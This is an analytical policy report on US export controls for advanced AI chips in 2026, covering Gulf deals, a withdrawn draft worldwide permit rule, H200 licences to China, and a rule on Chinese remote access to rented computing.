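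The known facts do not prove that the investment influenced BIS. MGX also got less than G42, because it still needs licences. BIS's defence arguments would support better treatment for the Emirates even if MGX did not exist, but they don't explain why BIS promised favourable review to one named investment company. BIS made that promise in a single sentence of the rule and gave no reason, which leaves the conflict-of-interest charge largely unanswered.

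### Where Saudi Arabia stands

BIS did not extend the July rule to Saudi Arabia, so suppliers there still need licences. Humain has the largest known approval, for the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s.

In August 2026 AMD, Cisco and Humain announced that systems with AMD's MI355X chip were running in Saudi Arabia and serving customers, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). These chips may count towards the limit in the November approval, since the Commerce Department described that limit as an "equivalent" and did not restrict it to Nvidia products.

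In October Humain and Nvidia announced a plan for about 27,000 more chips and up to 84 megawatts of capacity, starting before the end of the year. Fifty megawatts of that capacity is for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The plan might fit within the existing approval if Humain has used little of it so far, but Humain's larger plans would exceed it. Humain and Elon Musk's company xAI have announced a 500-megawatt data centre, which would need roughly 250,000 GB300s on TrendForce's figures. The July rule lets xAI take any number of chips to the Emirates without a licence, but it does not cover xAI's Saudi site.

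Hancock reported in November 2026 that Gulf governments were worried about slower approvals because Jensen Huang's departure as head of Nvidia had given American lawmakers new arguments for stricter chip controls. Soliman told her that the deals with G42 and Humain are based on agreements between governments and should survive. A slowdown would affect Saudi Arabia first, because Humain depends on further licences for most of the chips it wants, while G42 needs no further licences until April.

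## The draft worldwide permit rule of March 2026

By early 2026 BIS had negotiated chip sales with two Gulf governments but still had no general replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule. It had planned to propose one in August 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), but missed that date. On 26 February 2026 it sent a draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews rules before publication. Under the draft, exporters would have needed American permission to send AI chips almost anywhere, with terms that depended on the size of the buyer's installation. BIS withdrew the draft 15 days after submitting it.

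The government never published the text, so all the figures come from press reports, which don't fully agree. Axios's *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026) described a 129-page document that was BIS's sixth draft, and reporters may have seen or heard about different versions.

### The three levels

Bloomberg first reported the draft rule on 5 March, and Reuters reported the same day on a document it had seen. The table compares the levels in Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* with those Alper and Nellis of Reuters found in the document.

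| Size of installation | Tom's Hardware | Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 chips | Quick licence review | Possibly a licence, with an exemption for buyers and exporters that accept technical controls |
| Between 1,000 and 200,000 | Authorisation before the licence application, disclosure of business activities, possible inspections | Government assurances for up to 100,000 chips; possible visits by US officials for up to 200,000 |
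| 200,000 or more | Investment in American AI infrastructure and security assurances from the buyer's government | Investment in American data centres or security guarantees |

Tom's Hardware gave the levels in GB300s, while Reuters referred only to "chips".

A German university that wanted 500 GB300s would have been at the lowest level. Such a purchase needed no licence under the existing rules, but under the draft the supplier would have had to go through a quick review or qualify for the exemption. In the Reuters version, the exemption required the exporter to monitor the chips and the buyer to run software that stopped them from being linked to others in a cluster. This can't have meant a ban on all links, because Nvidia sells GB300s in servers of 72 connected chips. BIS presumably wanted to stop buyers from combining several small purchases into one large system.

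A Japanese cloud company that wanted 5,000 chips would have needed approval before it could apply for a licence, and then the licence itself. It might also have had to admit American inspectors. According to Reuters, the Japanese government would have had to give assurances too.

Very few projects would have reached the top level. 200,000 GB300s need about 390 megawatts before cooling, based on the power figures used for Stargate UAE. The 500-megawatt site that Humain and xAI plan in Saudi Arabia would have qualified. The two reports differ on whether such a project would have needed both investment and security assurances or only one of them. The difference matters to a government that could promise security but had no sovereign wealth fund to invest.

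### How the draft measured size

The AI Diffusion Rule had measured shipments by aggregate TPP, while the draft apparently used the number of chips of a single model. A buyer can understand "1,000 GB300s" without arithmetic, but applying the unit to other products requires a conversion rate. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) described the lowest level as covering GB300s "or chips with equivalent computing capacity". None of the reports explained how BIS would have calculated equivalence for an AMD chip, or whether it would have updated the figures when Nvidia released something faster.

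The draft also measured the size of the buyer's installation. Tom's Hardware described the top level as applying to clusters that one entity operated in one country. Companies would have had no national allocation to race for, and an operator could not have avoided the top level by splitting its deliveries, though it might have done so by building in several countries. Fudan University gave the example of Nscale, a British company that planned to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 GB300s. If Nscale had spread the chips over several countries, each national total could have stayed in the middle level. It is unclear whether BIS would have combined the holdings of companies with the same parent.

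The biggest change was that BIS's draft would have made investment a standard condition for the largest projects, whereas the Gulf governments had promised investment in separate negotiations. The Commerce Department presented this as continuity, saying in a statement on X on 5 March that it had "successfully advanced exports through our historic Middle East agreements" and was discussing how to formalise that approach.

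The draft would have differed in some ways from those agreements. The approvals for G42 and Humain, each for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, would have fallen in the middle level, where neither report mentioned investment. Buyers would have known from the threshold when negotiations over investment began, but nobody reported a formula for how much they would have to invest.

### Objections and withdrawal

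The Commerce Department denied that it was bringing back the AI Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". Tom's Hardware replied that parts of the draft would be even more burdensome. Companies in the 18 allied countries that the AI Diffusion Rule had favoured would have needed pre-authorisation for more than 1,000 GB300s. The draft was less strict than the earlier rule in that the version Reuters saw did not control model weights.

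Tom's Hardware also calculated that requiring buyers to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar they spent at home would double the price of the hardware. That overstates the cost, because the buyer would own an asset that might earn a return. The buyer would still have had to raise twice the capital, which is much harder for an ordinary data centre company than for Abu Dhabi.

Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, told Reuters the rule could help stop diversion to China and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure. But he thought the worldwide licence requirement was too broad and suggested that the administration wanted leverage over allies. The reported levels give his suspicion some support. Inspections and disclosure are clearly relevant to diversion, but a German investment in a Texas data centre would not show who was using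 the chips in Germany.

Fudan University argued that the rule would undermine other countries' sovereignty, because American inspections and demands for customer information would turn foreign data centres into something like US enclaves. The university is in China, which the controls target, and it guessed what BIS would demand where the leaked terms were incomplete. Still, a European operator could reasonably have worried about giving a foreign government confidential customer details.

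The rule might have helped some buyers. Axios' *Nvidia and AMD chips could be subject to U.S. approvals* (2026) noted that permits could slow sales or provide a structure for speeding them up. A Saudi company that wanted 800 chips already needed a licence, so a quick, reliable review would have been an improvement. Investors were not very alarmed. Nvidia and AMD shares fell on the news, but Nvidia closed up 0.2% and AMD closed down only 1.3%.

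One White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect what President Trump had said about export controls or the administration's policy of encouraging exports. Another called it a "very, very early set of ideas". That description is hard to reconcile with the fact that BIS had already submitted a sixth version for review. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) describes that submission as a final rule.

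BIS withdrew the draft on 13 March, which changed no existing licence requirement. OIRA's record gives no reason for the withdrawal, according to BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls*. A US official told Freifeld of Reuters that the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft". A former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration about how to combine AI dominance with national security. The White House comments to Axios eight days earlier make that explanation plausible, but no one has confirmed it.

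### Whether BIS could have handled the applications

According to *US withdraws draft rule calling for global AI chip permits* (Eastland, 2026), the draft would have given BIS's licensing office a large role in reviewing sales case by case. That office was already slow and short of staff. There is no public estimate of how many extra applications the rule would have produced. If there had been 3,000 a year, they would have added about 10% to the 30,500 applications BIS processed in 2025.

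The number of reviews would have depended mostly on the rules for the lowest level, since small orders are presumably the most common. BIS would have had little to review if exporters could have used an exemption without waiting for an answer. If every order had needed a licence, even a quick one, BIS would also have had to review orders from universities and small cloud companies in dozens of allied countries.

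Middle-level projects would have been fewer, but each would have taken more work. Inspecting 100 data centres before delivery would have nearly tripled the number of pre-licence checks from the 54 that BIS completed in fiscal year 2025. BIS could have absorbed inspections after delivery more easily because it already did far more of them, although inspecting a data centre with 50,000 chips would probably have taken longer than most.

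Government assurances could have caused the longest delays. G42 had waited six months even with a government framework in place. If BIS had required assurances for projects well below 200,000 chips, as Reuters reported, American officials might have had to negotiate with many governments at once. BIS could probably have run the system with the staff it had in March 2026 if it had set a generous exemption for small shipments and accepted assurances that covered a whole country. Otherwise, waits would probably have grown longer.

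### The American AI Exports Program

Three days after BIS withdrew the draft, the Commerce Department invited companies to join the American AI Exports Program, which promotes American AI abroad (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026). President Trump had ordered the program's creation in July 2025. The International Trade Administration, the part of the department that promotes exports, runs it.

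Companies form a consortium and propose a "full-stack" package. International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) lists five required layers:

- hardware, which can include chips, servers and cloud services;
- systems for preparing and labelling data;
- AI models;
- security for the models and systems;
- applications for particular uses, such as healthcare or education.

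An American company must lead the consortium, and companies from countries of concern cannot join. The department presumes the hardware has enough American content if at least 51% of its value comes from the United States, although it may accept less. The consortium doesn't need a buyer when it applies. If the department approves ("designates") the package, American officials add it to a menu they offer to foreign governments and companies. The call for proposals sets no limit on the number of chips in a package.

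#### Whether a package gets a licence faster

On the programme's website, *AI Consortia*, the U.S. Department of Commerce promises designated consortia "prioritized processing for export license applications" at BIS. In the call for proposals, however, priority is only one of several benefits that officials may grant when they consider it to be in the American interest. The call neither guarantees that BIS will approve a licence nor sets a deadline for the decision.

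Designation also leaves much of the licence review undone. BIS needs to know who will own and use the chips, but a consortium can win designation before it has a customer. The programme asks for early information about export controls, which may save some time later. The priority helps with a sale to Saudi Arabia but not where the chips need no licence, as in most sales to Germany.

Giving some applications priority will also lengthen the wait for others unless BIS adds staff or works faster. If most large exporters belong to a designated consortium, they may compete for the same reviewers. BIS does not appear to have published review times for applications linked to the programme, so it is too early to tell whether they are reviewed faster.

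#### Approvals by late 2026

The programme received 78 applications by its June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times the number expected, IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also warned that the Commerce and State Departments lacked the staff for their growing commercial diplomacy work.

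The department designated the first 33 consortia on 16 November. It had aimed to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete proposal, so even complete applications filed on the last day should have had an answer by about mid-September. By November the department had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence". Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reported that one package came from the business software company Salesforce and combined its cloud service with its own and other companies' models. A second phase, for groups that form around a single deal and need not offer all five layers, was due to open on 30 November.

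These 33 approvals only give companies a place on the programme's list of offerings. No sale or export licence resulting from the programme appears to have been announced by early December. *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warned in June against using the programme to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Salesforce illustrates the problem, since it says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The programme will have achieved more if it wins customers who would otherwise have bought Chinese systems, which the number of designations does not measure.

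### The search for another replacement

By August 2026, the administration was working on a narrower rule. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported that a small group there was drafting controls on Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described the draft as a "cut-down" version of the AI Diffusion Rule and said officials might share it with industry in September.

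The resulting rule appeared in November, with no worldwide permit and no 200,000-chip level. BIS issued it, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). BIS had produced six versions of its own draft but had apparently lost control of the replacement.

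The Commerce Department meanwhile kept making deals with individual governments. Later that month it announced an agreement to allow exports of "tens of billions of dollars" of advanced chips to Qatar (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

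## Licences for H200 and MI325X chips to China

In January 2026, six weeks before it sent its worldwide draft to the White House, BIS published a rule on AI chips for China that included a volume limit. The rule covers Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and less powerful chips. In November a House committee released BIS's records of approved licences, which list the number of chips for several named buyers. BIS normally keeps such details confidential, so the records are the best public evidence of what large approved licences look like.

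### The H20 in 2025

The H200 licences followed an unsuccessful attempt to sell China a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20. The Trump administration barred H20 exports in April 2025 and allowed them again four months later in return for a 15% fee, according to *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*. The Chinese government then kept the H20 out and told local companies to buy Huawei's chips instead. Hawkins and King report in *US considers capping Nvidia H200 chips at 75,000 per Chinese customer* that AMD did sell some units of an equivalent chip.

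President Trump next considered letting Nvidia sell its newer Blackwell chips to China, but several senior advisers urged him not to. On 8 December 2025 he announced a compromise. Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 has about six times the computing power of the H20.

### The conditions for case-by-case review

BIS reviews an application case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X is closer to the limits, at about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's B200, the standard Blackwell chip, exceeds both limits, so applications to export it still face a presumption of denial.

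Only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau can get this treatment. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips that reach China from other countries, and for Chinese companies' sites abroad. In addition to meeting the conditions on volume and factory capacity, an exporter must:

- show that the sale will not delay any existing or new order from an American customer;
- state how many of the chips American customers have received, and explain any change in the chip's specifications since its launch;
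- confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons uses, and that no military or blacklisted user will get remote access;
- describe the buyer's physical security and how it screens its own customers;
- list any customers from China, Macau, Russia, Iran and four other countries that will rent the chips remotely;
- confirm that an independent American laboratory will check every shipment before it leaves.

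If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the buyer won't pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to users not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

The supply condition is hard to meet literally because a company can't know which new American orders will arrive next month. BIS relaxed it by allowing for normal delivery times.

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in any party to the sale. It can test a sample from each batch instead of every chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) described the purpose as verifying "performance and security", but the rule requires the laboratory to confirm only the technical specifications. Testing should catch an exporter that ships a faster chip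 under an approved name. It can't show who will use the chip, so BIS relies heavily on what the exporter and the buyer tell it about that. BIS promised to check the certifications routinely, using "any methods it deems appropriate".

### How the government collects its 25%

The Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the EAR, prohibits fees for processing licence applications. The government collects the money as an import tariff, possibly to get around this ban, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

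The tariff depends on the condition that the chips ship from the United States. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200, so Nvidia must first bring the chips to America, where the importer pays 25% of their value. After the laboratory tests them, Nvidia can send them on to China. President Trump imposed the tariff from 15 January in the proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026). He exempted chips for American data centres, research, startups, repairs and other domestic uses, so the tariff falls mainly on chips passing through the country to buyers abroad. He also ruled out drawback, the refund that importers can often claim when they re-export goods.

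The 25% tariff applies to a very narrow set of chips. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* gives two ranges. The first, which includes the H200, covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s. The second, which includes the MI325X, covers chips with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s. The H100's memory bandwidth is below both ranges, so it could apparently go to China under the same licensing policy without the tariff.

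The tariff is a share of the chips' value at import, whereas Trump had announced a share of revenue. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If the import value had equalled the sale price, the tariff would have raised $600 million.

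### The 50% ceiling

The rule caps a chip's shipments to China and Macau at half of its shipments for use in the United States. If Nvidia has shipped 600,000 H200s for US use, it can ship up to 300,000 to China and Macau.

BIS explained the limit in units of product in its introduction to the rule, but the binding text uses aggregate TPP. For a single model, both measures give the same limit. The 600,000 chips have an aggregate TPP of about 9.5 billion, and half of that, 4.7 billion, equals about 300,000 H200s.

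The American total runs from the chip's first commercial shipment to the date of the licence application. If Nvidia sold another 100,000 H200s in the United States and then applied again, its ceiling would rise to 350,000. The total never resets, and it does not fall when American customers retire their chips. Each model has its own ceiling, so H200 sales would not raise AMD's ceiling for the MI325X. A chip that Nvidia made only for China, like the H20, would have a ceiling of zero.

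The ceiling limits the seller's total exports and sets no separate limit on the size of a shipment. Nvidia could use its 300,000 chips on one order from Tencent or on 300 orders of 1,000 each. If it had already exported 299,500, an order for 1,000 would exceed the ceiling, even though a first order for 300,000 would not. BIS can still refuse any order based on its circumstances, but the rule doesn't set a number of chips that triggers closer review.

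If a server maker buys chips from Nvidia and seeks its own licence, how the ceiling applies is less clear, because BIS did not specify whether the company should count only its own American sales or everyone's.

Officials discussed two other limits that BIS never published. Hawkins and King reported in March 2026 that the administration had set a limit of one million chips for China as a whole and was considering a cap of 75,000 for each Chinese customer, counting AMD's and Nvidia's chips together. 75,000 chips would be enough for a data centre of roughly 100 megawatts, but less than half of what Alibaba and ByteDance had privately told Nvidia they wanted. The cap would have come closer to defining a large order than the 50% ceiling did, but it too would have applied to a buyer's total purchases, not to a single order.

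### The licences BIS approved

Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters that by July 2026 the Commerce Department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 licence applications. On 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made licensing records public using a power in the Export Control Reform Act. In *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), the committee called the release the most detailed disclosure in that law's history.

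Records released by a House panel include a BIS summary dated 11 May 2026 that covers H200 and MI325X chips from December 2025 to May 2026, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). Companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 of these chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868 across 21 applications.

| Buyer | Chips approved | Aggregate TPP if all were H200s |
|---|---|---|
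| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 | 2.4 billion |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 1.2 billion |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 0.7 billion |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.06 billion |
| All others | 607,868 | 9.6 billion |
| Total | 879,868 | 13.9 billion |

The average approved application was for about 42,000 chips. That is more than the 35,000 GB300s approved for G42, but much less computing power, because each GB300 has the computing power of several H200s. BYD's 4,000 chips and Tencent's 150,000 went through the same procedure under the same published terms.

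Alibaba was approved for 75,000 chips, the number officials had discussed in March, and Tencent for 150,000. BIS may have capped each customer at 75,000 and counted a Tencent subsidiary as a separate customer, or it may have made an exception for Tencent. Nvidia had asked for far more, including 445,000 H200s for Tencent in an application dated 19 December 2025.

It is unclear what happened to the other 2.56 million chips that companies had asked to sell. BIS may have denied some applications, returned others without action, and still had some under review on 11 May. Hawkins and King offer a partial explanation. Their sources said most H200 requests were for use outside China. Alibaba, for example, wanted to install H200s in Malaysian data centres. The administration refused to allow this, so such applications could not be approved as filed. The total may also count some demand twice if competing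 suppliers applied to serve the same buyer.

The approvals are below the reported limit of one million, but outsiders can't easily check them against the 50% ceiling because neither Nvidia nor AMD appears to publish domestic sales by model. To export all 879,868 chips, the companies would need to have sold at least 1.76 million of the two models in the United States.

BIS also granted all the approvals fairly quickly, within about five months of Trump's announcement. By comparison, companies exporting mainly to China told CSIS that their median review took 210 days. An Nvidia spokesman said the review and licensing process took more than half a year, but he may have been including later steps or licences that BIS approved after 11 May.

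### From approval to delivery

BIS marked the approved licences "Approved, not shipped" in its decision records. Deliveries had begun by 14 July, when Kessler told the House committee that the quantity was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Reuters' sources said that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s by November.

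At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October would equal roughly 80,000 H200s, or 9% of the number approved by May.

On the American side, a licence holder still had to import the chips, pay the tariff and get them tested. Before the approvals, Nvidia had complained that such onerous conditions might deter Chinese companies from buying. These steps probably explain some of the delay between May and July, but not why deliveries stayed low after that.

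The Chinese government was the larger obstacle. It requires its own approval for imports, and it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that it began letting in limited numbers of H200s in the summer, but that each company had to keep most of its American-licensed allowance outside the mainland. But the US government would not let Chinese companies use the chips in data centres abroad. Hong Kong may have been one of the few places that satisfied both governments, because it is outside the mainland but counts as part of China under the EAR.

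About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November, waiting for Beijing to approve large-scale imports, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the licensed sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia also described its shipments under the H200 programme as "limited". It may not have recorded most of the stock as sold, or the sources' estimate may be too high.

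On 17 November Nvidia said that it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. It did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

### Arguments over the sales

Huang had argued that Chinese AI companies should stay dependent on American technology, because if they kept buying from Nvidia, Huawei would earn less, attract fewer software developers and find it harder to compete abroad. Kessler made a similar case when BIS published the rule, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Commerce Secretary Lutnick was less committed. He called the arrangement "the president's deal" and said that plenty of people disagreed with Huang's reasoning.

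The requests for 3.4 million chips are good evidence that Chinese companies would still buy American chips if they could. But Beijing decides how many enter the country, and it can admit just enough to cover what Huawei cannot supply. In that case, the sales would help Chinese AI developers without doing much to slow Huawei.

Critics mainly object that the chips will help China build better AI models. Some officials regard limits on volume as the most important safeguard, because a million H200s in one cluster would make one of the world's largest supercomputers. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, countered that the approvals were "not that many" and that BIS had approved only about one chip in four, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). He also called the shipments a rounding error compared with the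 size of the market. That is a reasonable point about Nvidia's business, but the security risk depends more on what a single buyer could do with its chips than on market share. Tencent's 150,000 chips would fill about 200 megawatts of data centres, scaling up from the 100-megawatt estimate for 75,000.

The identity of the buyers caused the most anger in November. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which together account for 31% of the approved chips, are all on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. According to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had conducted any serious security review. He spoke of chips "shipped" to these companies, although the records show only approvals.

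BIS has a partial defence, because it approved some of the licences before the Pentagon added the buyers to its list. The list also does not ban exports by itself, and the EAR define military end users separately. But Hawkins and King had reported in early March that Washington had designated, or planned to designate, three of China's four biggest technology companies. Reviewers probably knew of the concern before they approved at least some of these sales.

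Mast also objected to Maginfra and New Matrix, intermediaries named in Nvidia's applications, calling them fake companies and suspected smuggling fronts. According to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), The New York Times found that New Matrix had an empty office in Beijing and ties to a blacklisted company, and that the Commerce Department had cleared it to assemble H200 servers. The House committee said that every Nvidia and AMD application rated the risk of diversion as "low". Identical ratings are little help in distinguishing the risk posed by Alibaba from that posed by New Matrix.

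BIS replied that several agencies take part in licensing decisions and that Congress had also received information about denials. The Commerce Department pointed to the additional security requirements in the January rule. Those requirements might not have covered New Matrix, because the conditions on physical security and customer screening apply to the ultimate consignee, and a company that only assembles servers for someone else is probably not that consignee.

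## The November 2026 rule on data centres and five more countries

In January 2026 BIS kept its presumption of denial for chips going to Chinese companies' data centres outside China. Some exporters had been unsure since May 2025 whether they needed a licence to supply those data centres, and BIS answered that in guidance on 31 May 2026. Its November rule, which is now in force, extended the controls on chips that Chinese companies buy abroad to cover chips they rent there, and added a licence requirement for five countries.

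### The dispute over Chinese subsidiaries abroad

The doubt arose because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved part of the 2023 headquarters requirement into its new worldwide licence requirement, and BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement. The part that moved covered the more powerful chips, those in 3A090.a.

The part about less powerful chips never changed, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS clarifies that license requirements for advanced computing items* notes. An exporter that read the announcement broadly could therefore have concluded that a Malaysian subsidiary of Alibaba needed a licence for a weaker chip but not for Nvidia's best chips.

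BIS rejected that reading, writing in the guidance that its non-enforcement policy had covered only requirements that were new in the AI Diffusion Rule. A spokesperson told Reuters that the licence requirements had "been in place since 2023". Chris McGuire, the former official who later criticised the H200 approvals, disagreed. In a post quoted by Asia Times, he wrote that BIS had potentially allowed Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips "all legally and without a license".

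The requirement probably remained legally binding, because it stayed in the text of the EAR throughout and a press release can't repeal a regulation. But there was a gap in enforcement, because BIS would have had trouble penalising an exporter that had relied on the agency's own announcement. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, described "industry-wide confusion" about how to apply the policy.

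Nobody has established how many chips went through the loophole. One chip industry source told Reuters the number was in the hundreds of thousands. Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it because BIS had already imposed the requirement on the company in a letter. But that letter would not have stopped a server maker from selling machines with Nvidia chips inside. The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* reported that officials were worried about this kind of sale, through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore and Malaysia.

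BIS allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using and servicing the chips until further notice, but did not define the term. It also pointed exporters to its procedure for disclosing their own violations, which Greenberg Traurig took as a possible sign of tougher enforcement. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, treated the permission as evidence that unlicensed sales had taken place. Its *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) called on the government to start revoking access to the chips. The permission suggests that BIS thought such sales likely, but it does not show how many there were.

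Two and a half weeks later, exporters were still asking what the guidance covered. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance applied to both the chips and servers containing them.

### The control on rented computing power

The guidance made clear that a Chinese company needed a licence to own even one advanced AI chip in Malaysia, but the company could still rent thousands of them. BIS closed most of that route with a new section of the EAR, 744.24, which it called "a logical extension of existing controls". The rule appeared on 16 November and took effect three days later.

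Suppose an American server maker sells 5,000 H100s to a German-owned data centre near Frankfurt. The sale would normally need no licence, but it does need one if the server maker knows that the operator has agreed to rent 1,000 of the chips to a company in Shanghai. Those 1,000 chips have an aggregate TPP of 15.8 million, and BIS defines a "significant" amount of computing power as more than 12 million, or about 758 H100s. If the Shanghai company were renting only 500 chips, or 7.9 million TPP, the sale could go ahead without a licence.

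This control depends on how much computing power a data centre provides to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, not on the data centre's own size. Once that amount passes the threshold, the requirement applies to chips for use in the data centre, apparently including the 4,000 that the Frankfurt operator meant for German customers. This helps explain why Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese companies from the rest.

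How to count several Chinese customers is less clear. BIS's introduction refers to "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another. Two unrelated customers with 7 million TPP each would exceed the threshold together but not separately, so a cautious operator would combine their totals.

At the time of sale, the exporter's knowledge triggers the requirement. The EAR define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't avoid the requirement by not asking. BIS also applies the requirement to "direct or indirect" access, so an operator that rents its chips to a Singaporean reseller has to consider who the reseller's customers are.

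#### Linked data centres and later changes

An operator could try to stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's computing over several buildings, so BIS counts "linked" data centres together. These are sites that share resources, balance their workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose two sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, each provide 400 H100s to the same Chinese company. Each site has about 6.3 million TPP, but if they are linked, the total is about 12.6 million and they need a licence.

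A Chinese company could apparently still rent 11 million TPP from each of ten data centres that have no connection with one another. Splitting the chips this way would make it hard to train one very large model, because chips training the same model have to exchange data constantly. It would hinder running finished models much less, because each site can answer requests independently.

The requirement also applies after delivery. If the Frankfurt operator had no Chinese customers when it bought the chips, the original sale would have been lawful without a licence. If it later began renting 1,000 H100s to the Shanghai company, the operator itself would need a licence. The same applies to anyone who bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

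BIS can regulate the operator in this way because the EAR treat a change in an item's end use within a foreign country as a transfer, which may need a licence. It therefore did not have to reverse its 2009 and 2014 opinions that renting out computing power is not an export. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, Wiley Rein conclude that the rule does not entirely overturn those opinions but "materially narrows" them. A Chinese company that rents chips in Texas appears to be outside the new control, because a chip that never leaves the United States is never exported.

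BIS sets no minimum share of American content here, so a server assembled in Taiwan from mostly foreign parts is covered if it contains an AI chip that is subject to the control. For many other products, the EAR do not apply to foreign-made items with only a small share of American content.

#### The exemption for recommender systems

No licence is needed for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media company shows next. BIS reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters commercially because Chinese shopping and video companies have many customers outside China.

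The exemption depends on what the chips do, so a company can't qualify just by being a retailer. That could be difficult to police. A customer could use the same servers for recommendations during the day and for training a language model at night, and an operator that rents out whole machines may not see the difference. Operators that rely on the exemption will probably want a contractual promise from the customer and some way of checking it.

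#### How BIS will review applications

BIS will judge applications under section 744.24 case by case, which is more favourable than the presumption of denial that Chinese companies face when they try to buy chips for their own sites abroad. The difference makes some sense, because an independent operator can cut off a customer that breaks the rules, but no outside operator can do that to a company that owns its chips. Case-by-case review also lets officials approve very large rentals, however, and BIS has set no upper limit.

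### Services that already exist

Some data centres were already providing more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule. Those that want to continue must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, or "face future export restrictions".

The deadline is tight because BIS requires operators to have the licence by then, not just to have applied. An operator that filed on 1 December would have 78 days to get one. BIS took an average of 62 days to process all applications in 2025, but many chip exporters reported waits several times as long. The operator would also need time to find out who ultimately owns each customer.

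The threat of "future export restrictions" is also unusual. It could mean anything from a refusal of the next licence to a place on the Entity List, so an operator can't easily weigh it against the revenue from a large customer. Operators can argue that they broke no rule, because BIS had told the industry for years that providing remote computing was not an export. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legal status of such earlier arrangements "significant but contestable".

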